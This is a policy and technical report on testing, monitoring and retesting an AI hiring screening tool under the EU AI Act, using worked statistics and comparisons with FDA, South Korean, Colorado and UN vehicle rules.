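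The strongest practical argument for internal control is that there may be too few specialists to carry out outside assessments. In a hypothetical first year in which 3,000 providers each needed an assessment that took 40 days of a specialist's time, the work would require 600 specialists, each working 200 days. Few people have the necessary skills in statistics, security and the subject area, and AI developers compete to hire them.

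It is unclear how many notified bodies EU countries have designated for the AI Act, but there is good evidence of delay. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late even in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the slow development of national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. The Commission also plans guidelines on how to designate notified bodies. A company that needs one should check the Commission's public list early, because a body designated for medical devices isn't automatically designated for the AI Act.

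Until the standards are ready, biometric companies cannot choose internal control, and some product manufacturers cannot use their exemption from outside assessment. Delays therefore increase demand for notified bodies when few may be available.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas in Annex III, including hiring, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. At present, internal control for hiring tools is easier to justify by the shortage of assessors than by its reliability. Providers can still pay independent testers voluntarily, and having them rerun the few tests that matter most to applicants would cost much less than a full assessment.

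### Sandboxes and real-world trials

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises a provider before its system is released. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox, which it can share with other countries, and small companies can generally use them for free. The authority advises the provider on what the Act requires and writes an exit report on the results. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take that report positively into account, which should speed up conformity assessment.

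An exit report could be valuable while there is no accuracy standard, although it isn't a certificate. The software company could ask whether 85% is a defensible pass mark before it sells any copies. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the Act during the sandbox, but it remains liable for any damage.

Article 60 also allows providers of Annex III systems to run trials outside a sandbox. Such trials can show how people respond to a system, which tests on stored data can't. In a trial of the screening tool, two recruiters could read every application, one with the score and one without. Comparing their decisions would show whether a high score makes recruiters less critical.

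The provider has to send a plan to the market surveillance authority and register the trial. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A plan may therefore be approved without anyone having read it. A trial can last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six.

Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. In hiring, reversing an output is difficult once the employer has given the job to someone else, so the employer should base its decisions on the judgment of the recruiter who doesn't see the scores.

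Requiring consent can leave a trial with too little data on the groups of most concern. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 qualified applicants have foreign degrees, but only 60 of them agree to take part. If the tool shortlists 48 of those 60, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 88%, so the trial can't show whether the tool meets the 85% mark for this group. The people who refuse may also differ from those who agree, for instance because software has rejected them before. A longer trial wouldn't correct for that difference.

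## Retesting after changes and monitoring in use

Version 2.4 of the screening tool found 90% of qualified applicants with two-column CVs in applications collected before its release. Although this result remains true of that version and those applications, it stops being good evidence about current use once something relevant changes.

### What makes a result expire

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
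| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Applicants start writing their CVs with AI | Sensitivity and specificity on recent applications |
| Users | Recruiters begin to trust high scores without reading the CV | Recruiters and the tool together |
| Training | The provider retrains on the past year's applications | Every test that depends on the scores, including group results |
| A supplier's model | The supplier replaces the language model behind its online service | The same tests, plus consistency and resistance to attack |
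| Attacks | Someone publishes a new way to hide text | Security tests, although the tool is unchanged |

A supplier's update can seriously degrade a system even if the provider hasn't changed its own code. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Both models are now obsolete, but instructions tuned to one model can still work badly with its successor.

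A test result can also become out of date when a connected system changes. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The supplier of the risk-rating system recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives ratings outside the range on which its supplier validated it, and may perform worse even though nobody has altered it.

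### What to log

For each application, the provider of the screening tool needs to log the version of every component, the date, the employer and job, the score and the decision. It should also log the file type, language and length of the CV, any extraction failure, and what the recruiter did next. Without the recruiter's action, the provider can't tell from the log whether people are still checking the tool.

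The provider can collect this information itself if the tool runs on its servers. If employers run the tool on their own, the provider depends on them to collect it. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 from CEN-CENELEC, a provider that can't detect failures without the deployer's help must put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use, if they are necessary to reduce risk.

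The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for hiring. If recruitment takes three months and the first performance review comes a year later, the log may have been deleted before anyone can compare scores with job performance. As far as data protection law allows, the provider could delete the CV and keep the score, version and outcome, as with old test data.

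Checking for discrimination may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets deployers as well as providers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions suit occasional checks better than permanent monitoring.

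### Detecting a change in the inputs

Input drift is a change over time in the data a system receives. Monitoring it is cheap because it requires no labels. A common statistic, borrowed from credit scoring, is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (cᵦ − rᵦ) × ln(cᵦ / rᵦ)

Here rᵦ is the share of applications in band b in the reference period, and cᵦ is the share now. The bands can divide up any recorded quantity, such as CV length or, as here, the tool's own scores:

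| Score | Share at release | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 | 62% | 50% | 0.026 |
| 10 to 19 | 8% | 10% | 0.004 |
| 20 to 59 | 12% | 16% | 0.012 |
| 60 to 100 | 18% | 24% | 0.017 |

The total is 0.06. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this month's result would raise no alarm. Yet the share of applications above the cut-off of 20 has grown from 30% to 40%. Out of 10,000 applications, recruiters now receive 4,000 but have time for only 3,400. If only 2,000 applicants are qualified, as before, at least 2,000 of those shortlisted are unqualified. Specificity is then at most 75%, below the required 80%. The provider should therefore set limits on quantities tied to its own acceptance criteria, such as the shortlisted share, rather than rely on a general threshold for PSI.

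Small samples, by contrast, cause false alarms. With k bands, n current applications and N reference applications, chance alone produces an average population stability index (PSI) of about (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/N). For an employer with ten bands, 100 applications a month and a much larger reference sample, that average is about 0.09, and the PSI would pass 0.1 in roughly a third of months with no real change.

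Statistics computed on a system's inputs cannot detect a change in which outputs are correct. For example, an employer may start to need administrators who can manage budgets, while similar people keep applying with similar CVs and the screening tool scores them as before. The population stability index (PSI) would then stay near zero even though the tool was shortlisting the wrong people.

### Estimating accuracy when outcomes are late or missing

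Measuring accuracy in use requires data on outcomes, most of which is never available in hiring. The employer eventually learns how well its new staff perform, but never how rejected applicants would have performed. Good reviews of new staff therefore can't show how many qualified applicants the tool missed. Suppose the tool previously shortlisted 1,800 of 2,000 qualified applicants along with 1,200 unqualified ones, and now shortlists 1,400 qualified applicants and 933 unqualified ones. Precision is still 60%, so recruiters notice no difference, but sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70%.

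The provider can estimate sensitivity by having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications. Suppose the tool rejects 7,000 applications in a month, and recruiters read 700 of them and find 20 qualified people. The sample is a tenth of the rejections, so the tool missed about 200 qualified people. If recruiters also find 1,800 qualified people on the shortlist, the estimated sensitivity is 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval is 130 to 306 for the number missed and about 85.5% to 93% for sensitivity, so the lower end is just above the 85% limit. At five minutes an application, the extra reading takes 58 hours.

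Recruiters can find more of the missed people for the same effort by reading a larger share of the applications just below the cut-off. The estimate then has to weight each qualified person they find by the inverse of the chance of selecting that application:

estimated number missed = Σ 1/πᵢ

where πᵢ is that chance for person i. Someone from a band in which recruiters read half the applications counts as two, and someone from a band in which they read one in twenty counts as twenty.

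These audits are quick, but they measure whether the tool agrees with recruiters' judgements of CVs, not how well people perform at work. To measure that, an employer would have to hire some of the people the tool rejected, which few would agree to do. Interviewing a few of them is a more realistic compromise. The provider should still compare scores with performance reviews when these arrive, because the tool may make the same mistakes as recruiters in predicting who will do well.

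A hospital eventually learns which patients developed sepsis, including those its warning system missed. But a correct alarm may lead doctors to treat a patient in time to prevent it, and the alarm then looks false in the record.

### From an alarm to a retest or withdrawal

The CEN-CENELEC draft requires a provider's procedures to define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The definition can cover single events, several events within a set period, gradual shifts in performance, and tolerances within which a deviation is acceptable. As with a test's pass mark, deciding this beforehand matters because a company with paying customers will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss an alarm.

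For the screening tool, a jump in the share of applicants shortlisted or in extraction failures could trigger a larger audit within a week. If only part of the audit's interval for sensitivity falls below 85%, the provider labels more applications and repeats the affected tests. If the whole interval is below 85%, the provider stops automatic rejection and has recruiters read every application until it has fixed the problem. For some events, the provider should skip these steps and act immediately. For example, if the assistant sends one applicant's data to a stranger, the provider should disable the assistant's email access.

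If sensitivity fell to 80%, a monthly audit of 700 rejected applications would put the whole interval below 85% about 60% of the time, so the chance of detecting the fall within two months would be about 84%. By then the tool would have missed about 400 more qualified people than at 90% sensitivity. An employer with 200 applications a month can't detect the fall this way, because a tenth of its rejected applications would include, on average, fewer than one of the eight qualified people the tool missed. The provider can pool audits from many employers, but the average may then hide a fault that affects only one of them.

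### What studies of decay found

Models often get worse over time. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from areas such as healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. Quality declined in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. This figure is for unattended models tested on historical data, so it doesn't measure how often the decline harms users of deployed models.

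One aspect of a model's performance can deteriorate while the measure a provider monitors stays stable. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients and followed them over the next nine years of data. All seven still ranked patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A provider that monitored only AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this. With the screening tool, the same fault would put more and more unqualified people above a cut-off of 20.

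There is less evidence on whether monitoring catches decay in time, and most of it is also retrospective. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, used records of about 143,000 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts deaths. Monitoring without labels detected shifts in patients, admission routes and laboratory tests, and retraining after drift alarms improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data*, had less encouraging results with chest X-rays. Detection depended heavily on the sample size and the kind of patient, and measured performance was a poor indicator of whether the data had drifted.

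Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in 24 US hospitals around the start of the pandemic. Total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the rate per patient more than doubled. The patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

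Staff quickly notice a flood of alerts because it interrupts their work, but missed cases are much harder to notice. The same model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when the outside test described earlier found that it caught only a third of sepsis cases. This weakness was probably there from the start rather than a result of decay, but ordinary use hadn't revealed it. Wrongful rejections by a hiring tool are just as hard to notice, so its provider needs planned audits more than a hospital whose doctors complain about false alarms does.

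### Updates that fix some cases and break others

Regression testing checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. ("Regression" here means going backwards and has nothing to do with the statistical method.) The tester runs both versions on the same cases and compares the answers one by one. Suppose the provider retrains the tool, and version 2.5 finds 368 of 400 qualified applicants where version 2.4 found 360:

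| | Career-changers (60) | Others (340) | All (400) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by 2.4 | 51 | 309 | 360 |
| Newly found by 2.5 | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| No longer found | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Found by 2.5 | 39 | 329 | 368 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 90% to 92%, but for career-changers it falls from 85% to 65%. The overall improvement may be due to chance. If the two versions were equally sensitive, the 52 changed cases would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 22 about a third of the time. Among career-changers, a split at least as uneven as the observed 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. Provided the company had named this group before the test, it has much stronger evidence that the new version is worse for career-changers than that it is better overall.

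Cases that an update breaks can also do harm by surprising users. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make a system more accurate yet make the people who work with it perform worse, because they have learned when to trust the old version. For example, a recruiter who knows that a tool assesses career-changers well has no reason to start checking its assessments of them after an update.

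An acceptance criterion for updates should set a minimum average performance and also limit losses in particular groups and cases. The provider might require at least 85% sensitivity overall, no drop of more than three percentage points in any named group, and no failure on a short list of cases that must always work, such as a file with an empty page. The provider adds a case to that list after each fault. It also needs to test on fresh applications, since engineers see the listed cases repeatedly and would otherwise end up tuning the tool to them.

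Software companies often test an update on a random share of users. For a high-risk system, that may count as testing in real-world conditions, which requires a plan and consent under Article 60. Schnurr notes that the boundary between such testing and ordinary development is unclear. A more cautious method is to run the new version silently on stored applications and have recruiters read the ones where the two versions disagree.

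### Monitoring and incident reports under the Act

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and the data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interactions with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

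The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements start to apply to hiring tools. The stated aim was to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. Without a mandatory template, authorities will find it harder to compare providers. Article 72 also sets no minimum audit size or maximum time to detect a fault.

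Some failures also require a report to the market surveillance authority. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For a hiring tool, unlawful discrimination is the likeliest kind. *Article 73* requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and sets these outer limits:

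- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several EU countries
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for anything else

The reporting periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The CEN-CENELEC draft mentions the two-day limit only for critical infrastructure, so a company that sells a discriminatory tool across Europe should take its deadline from the Act.

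It is harder to say when someone becomes aware of a statistical failure. An audit might suggest on 1 March that the tool rejects too many people with foreign degrees, and a larger test might confirm it on 20 March. An authority could argue for either date, so the provider should record both dates and its reasons for waiting. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template that September, almost two months after the deadline in Article 73.

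The provider must investigate without delay, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers who repair the system before then could therefore break the law. They should first save a complete copy of the faulty version and its logs.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Article 43, as published by activeMind.legal, then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will keep using the system. If an employer makes the modification, the employer becomes the provider and is responsible for the assessment.

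Schnurr works through a case much like that of the screening tool. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify: extending the system to all the retailer's jobs, retraining it on the past twelve months of applications, lowering the cut-off through the supplier's own settings, and replacing the underlying language model.

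Whether a change to the screening tool is a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider assessed at the start. If the provider tested cut-offs from 10 to 30, an employer that moves from 20 to 15 stays within the assessment, but if it tested only 20, the same change might be a substantial modification. Extending a tool for office jobs to warehouse work changes its intended purpose. A new language model could affect nearly every result, so the provider would struggle to argue that an unplanned replacement was routine.

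Schnurr wants official guidelines to include criteria, a typology of changes and lists of example changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance for medical devices does. Such detail is needed because the word "affected" could cover almost any change in scores or very few. The paper comes from a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all gain from predictable rules, but Schnurr also warns against reading the exemption for testing too broadly.

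The Commission's general guide to product rules says that when a modification requires a new assessment, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. The provider of a hiring tool also carries out the new assessment itself, and the draft of EN 18286 requires validation of every modified version, even if the change is minor. Calling a change minor therefore saves the provider less work than one might expect.

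A significant design change also ends the exemption for systems first sold before December 2027, so a provider that has never assessed its system may have to test the whole system after a single update.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider that expects to retrain its model twice a year can include the retraining in the first assessment. Article 43 explicitly states that changes to systems that keep learning aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The same can apply to other systems, because the definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes in general, and draft EN 18286 allows for "other situations" besides continuous learning.

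The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what the FDA expects for AI.

| | Draft of EN 18286 | FDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What will change | Description of the changes and their expected effect on performance | Description of a limited number of specific modifications |
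| How the provider will test it | Step-by-step procedure with data, methods and acceptance limits | Protocol for data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates |
| What could go wrong | Impact assessment, including the combined effect of all changes | Impact assessment, including the combined effect of all changes |
| Who approves the plan | The provider itself for most Annex III systems, including hiring tools; a notified body where the law requires one | The FDA, when it authorises the device |

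The contents are so similar that a medical company could probably write one plan for both. The main difference is that an FDA reviewer can reject a vague plan or a lax limit before the device is sold. The guidance also tells manufacturers not to release an update that fails the agreed criteria. The European draft says only that providers "can" document these elements, and no outsider has to read the documentation for a hiring tool. A provider could therefore write a plan broad enough to cover almost any update and never have to reassess its product.

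A useful plan for the screening tool would be narrow. It might allow retraining every six months on new applications for office jobs, provided the language model and the kinds of data stay the same and each new version passes the update criteria on applications it has never seen. The plan would not cover adding video data or warehouse jobs.

The plan should compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If the plan allows each update to lower a group's sensitivity by up to three percentage points, five updates can lower it from 90% to 75% without breaking the rule.

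## Comparable rules for medical devices and in other countries

Before a company can sell most AI medical devices in the United States, a reviewer at the FDA reads its test results. The provider of the screening tool, by contrast, reviews its own. Rules elsewhere range from driving tests with numerical limits to a law that requires no testing at all:

| Regime | What the company must test | Who sees the results | Minimum scores | Attack tests |
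| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for a hiring tool | Accuracy, robustness and security | The provider, and authorities on request | None | Yes in effect, since the tool must resist attack |
| US medical devices | Performance in the intended use, and security | The FDA before sale; the public gets a summary | Case by case | Recommended |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Left to the company's own plans | The company, and the ministry if it investigates | None | Not mentioned separately |
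| Colorado, automated decisions | Nothing | Employers learn of known limitations | None | No |
| New York City, hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and ethnicity | Everyone | None | No |
| UN rules on automated lane keeping | Set driving scenarios | The approval authority | Yes | Yes, under a companion regulation |

### What the FDA expects in a submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device's performance serves as a rough pass mark, so the FDA doesn't have to set one. For example, software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans should do so about as well as the older device it is compared with.

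The FDA's main document on AI testing is still a draft. Its 67 pages cover a device's whole life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on its second-priority list. It is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is already final. Neither document binds manufacturers, but a company that ignores them can expect questions from its reviewer.

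On validation, the draft asks for much of what a careful provider of the screening tool would do anyway. The manufacturer should write the test plan and its criteria in advance, keep the test data independent of the training data and report confidence intervals. It should also break down the results by patient characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity, and by conditions of use such as scanner type. If a doctor will act on the output, the manufacturer may need to test the doctor and the device together. The EU AI Act largely leaves it to the provider to decide whether to do this combined test.

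The trial plan for a new kind of device can include a numerical target. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported results for 819 patients from ten primary care sites. The target for sensitivity was 85%, the same as for the screening tool, and the device reached 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. IDx-DR met its target but would have failed the stricter rule in the hiring example, which requires the whole interval to lie above 85%.

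The FDA's regulation for later devices of that kind requires a confidence interval for every performance measure. It also requires manufacturers to justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. Article 15 has no binding statistical rules of this sort, and neither it nor the FDA's regulation sets a minimum sensitivity.

The security requirements have a firmer legal basis than the AI draft. Manufacturers of connected devices must show reasonable assurance that their products are secure, list the software components and plan how to deal with new vulnerabilities. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device. The test report should state how independent and expert the testers were, how long they worked and what methods they used, so that a reviewer can judge how thorough they were. The AI draft adds threats such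 as data poisoning, evasion and model theft, but does not prescribe particular attacks. A manufacturer could try to persuade a reviewer that nobody has a motive to alter the pixels of an X-ray.

Devices built on generative models don't have their own guidance yet. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August to gather views on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach and wants it to guide how much evidence a manufacturer needs. A tool that explains a leaflet to patients would then need less testing than one that orders treatment.

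### The evidence behind cleared devices

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA had reviewed. For 126 of them, the manufacturer had used only retrospective data, collected before the study. None of the 54 devices the researchers classed as high-risk had a prospective study. The summaries for 93 devices reported no test at more than one site, and only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned results for demographic groups.

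Many of the tests were also small. Where a summary gave the sample size, the median was 300 patients. If 60 of those had the disease and the device found 54, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a confidence interval from about 80% to 95%. This interval is too wide to show that the device meets an 85% minimum, let alone for women or older patients.

A larger study found a similar pattern several years later. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices:

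| What the public record showed | Devices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 56% of all 903 |
| An explicit statement that there was no such study | 218 | 24% of all 903 |
| A prospective study | 41 | 8% of the 505 |
| A randomised trial | 12 | 2% of the 505 |
| Results by sex | 145 | 29% of the 505 |
| Results by age | 117 | 23% of the 505 |

At most 53 of the 903 devices, or 6%, therefore had public evidence from a prospective study or a randomised trial. The equivalent figure in the earlier study was 3%, so approval before sale had not made such evidence the norm.

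Both studies rely on public documents, and a manufacturer may give the FDA more than it publishes. Some products also don't need a prospective study. For software that removes noise from scans, for instance, developers can do much of the testing on stored images. The low figures result partly from secrecy and partly from weak testing, and outsiders can't tell how much is due to each.

Recalls give some indication of how AI-enabled medical devices perform after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation were recalled more often.

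Better tests would probably have prevented some of the early recalls. But companies listed on the stock market made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units, so more people can notice faults, or they may rush products to market. The study can't separate these explanations. A rate of 60 recalled devices in 950 also doesn't mean that the others work well, since a company recalls a device only after somebody finds a problem.

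### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea regulates AI across sectors, as the EU does, but with much lighter duties. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as hiring, loans, healthcare and transport. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), companies that offer such systems must have plans for managing risk, explaining outputs and protecting users, and must assign people to supervise the system. They must keep the supporting documents for five years and publish the main points of their plans, except for trade secrets.

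None of these headings requires a system to reach a set level of accuracy or resist attack. Testing appears in a lower-level guideline from the science ministry, which lists "testing and evaluation" as one of many steps in protecting users. The guideline sets no pass marks, and the law allows the minister only to recommend the detailed measures. A company could therefore comply even if its test plan were much weaker than the screening tool's.

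The law also protects different people. The ministry interprets the "user" of a hiring tool as the employer that buys it, so the user protection plan protects the employer, not the applicant. An assessment of effects on fundamental rights would cover applicants, but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies only have to make efforts to carry one out. Public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have had one, which gives some suppliers a commercial reason to do it.

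The screening tool may not even count as high-impact, because the guideline limits the hiring category to fully automated hiring. Recruiters choose whom to invite from the shortlist, which suggests that the tool falls outside this category. But they rarely read the applications below the cut-off, so for most rejected applicants the process is effectively automated. In the EU, the tool is high-risk whether or not the hiring is fully automated.

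*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports criticism in November that South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves unclear who must carry out which duties. The ministry has suspended fines and most investigations for at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest, except in serious cases such as deaths. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so even after that date a large company would have little financial reason to spend heavily on tests. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that follow-up amendments in July dealt with matters such as public purchasing and support for vulnerable groups.

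### Colorado drops the duty to assess

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. It would have required annual impact assessments that included performance metrics, as well as reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law never took effect because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments.

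Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and healthcare. Scoring and ranking applicants count, so the screening tool would be covered even though recruiters make the final choice. The developer must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and any material updates. Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain its role. A rejected applicant can then ask for a human review, which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

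The sections on developers and deployers do not require testing. Because a developer has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, this law on its own discourages it from looking for others. If the software company tests its tool on applicants with foreign degrees and gets a poor result, it has to warn employers, but it has nothing to disclose if it never runs the test. Discrimination law may still give it a reason to test.

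Colorado does, however, let applicants ask for the name of the tool, its developer and, where there is one, its version number, which helps them check a test result. An applicant who knows that version 2.3 made the decision, and that this version had failed its test on two-column CVs, can support a complaint much more easily. The human reviewer must also consider the available evidence and not default to the tool's output. An employer that records how often such reviews overturn a rejection will get a rough indication of the tool's errors, though only among people who complain.

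The law is due to start on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the January start date. The rules were still an interim draft at a hearing in late October, and *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least 12 more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be cured (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

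California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and give businesses a stronger, though indirect, reason to test. According to Zweifel-Keegan, businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person. An employer is exempt when a hiring tool only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer needs evidence that the tool works and doesn't discriminate to rely on this exemption with any confidence. But the rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer may first argue that they don't cover its tool.

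### A numerical test for automated driving

Vehicle regulators have gone furthest in specifying tests in the rules themselves. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

One of its scenarios is another car cutting in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, exceeds

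v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. The formula follows from simple physics. Braking at 6 m/s² removes the speed difference over a distance of v²/12 metres. Waiting 0.35 seconds before braking uses up another 0.35v metres. Dividing the total by v turns the distance into a time. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A car that hits the other vehicle from further away than this has failed, and the manufacturer can't argue that its own criterion was more appropriate.

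An independent technical service runs the track tests for the approval authority. The scenarios are public, but the service picks the exact speeds and distances, which makes it harder to build a car that performs well only in the test. The authority also examines the manufacturer's safety analysis, because no set of scenarios can cover everything that happens on a motorway. Under UN Regulation No. 155, the manufacturer must also test its cybersecurity measures, and the authority or its technical service checks a sample of them on a vehicle.

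The cut-in test can use a figure like 6 m/s² because everyone agrees on what a collision is and engineers know how hard a car can brake. Hiring has no equivalent figure, and a hiring rule would first need agreed labels. The cut-in test is a better model for testing the screening tool's robustness, where a right answer is easier to define. For example, a rule could require the tool to give no score to an empty page and let the inspector choose the file format.

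### Standards that several regimes can use

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI could help companies that sell in several countries use one set of tests for all of them. Part 2, published in 2025, explains how to apply the established ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI systems. Testers choose tests based on the risks, at levels from the data and the model up to the whole system. The plan for the series also includes parts on verification and validation, red teaming, and systems that respond to written prompts.

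The US standards institute NIST has no power to approve AI products. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, it asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and methods, and to test under conditions similar to those in which the system will be used. In 2025 it published an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST intends to take public comments on such texts, which it calls "zero drafts", and then give them to standards bodies as a starting point. This could shorten the slow early stage in which committee members argue over what a document should contain.

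Both efforts can make results easier to compare by specifying what a test report contains, but neither sets a pass mark for a hiring tool. The legal benefit depends on the country. The FDA recognises certain standards and accepts a manufacturer's declaration that it followed them. Korean law treats equivalent measures as compliance in some circumstances. In the EU, only cited harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

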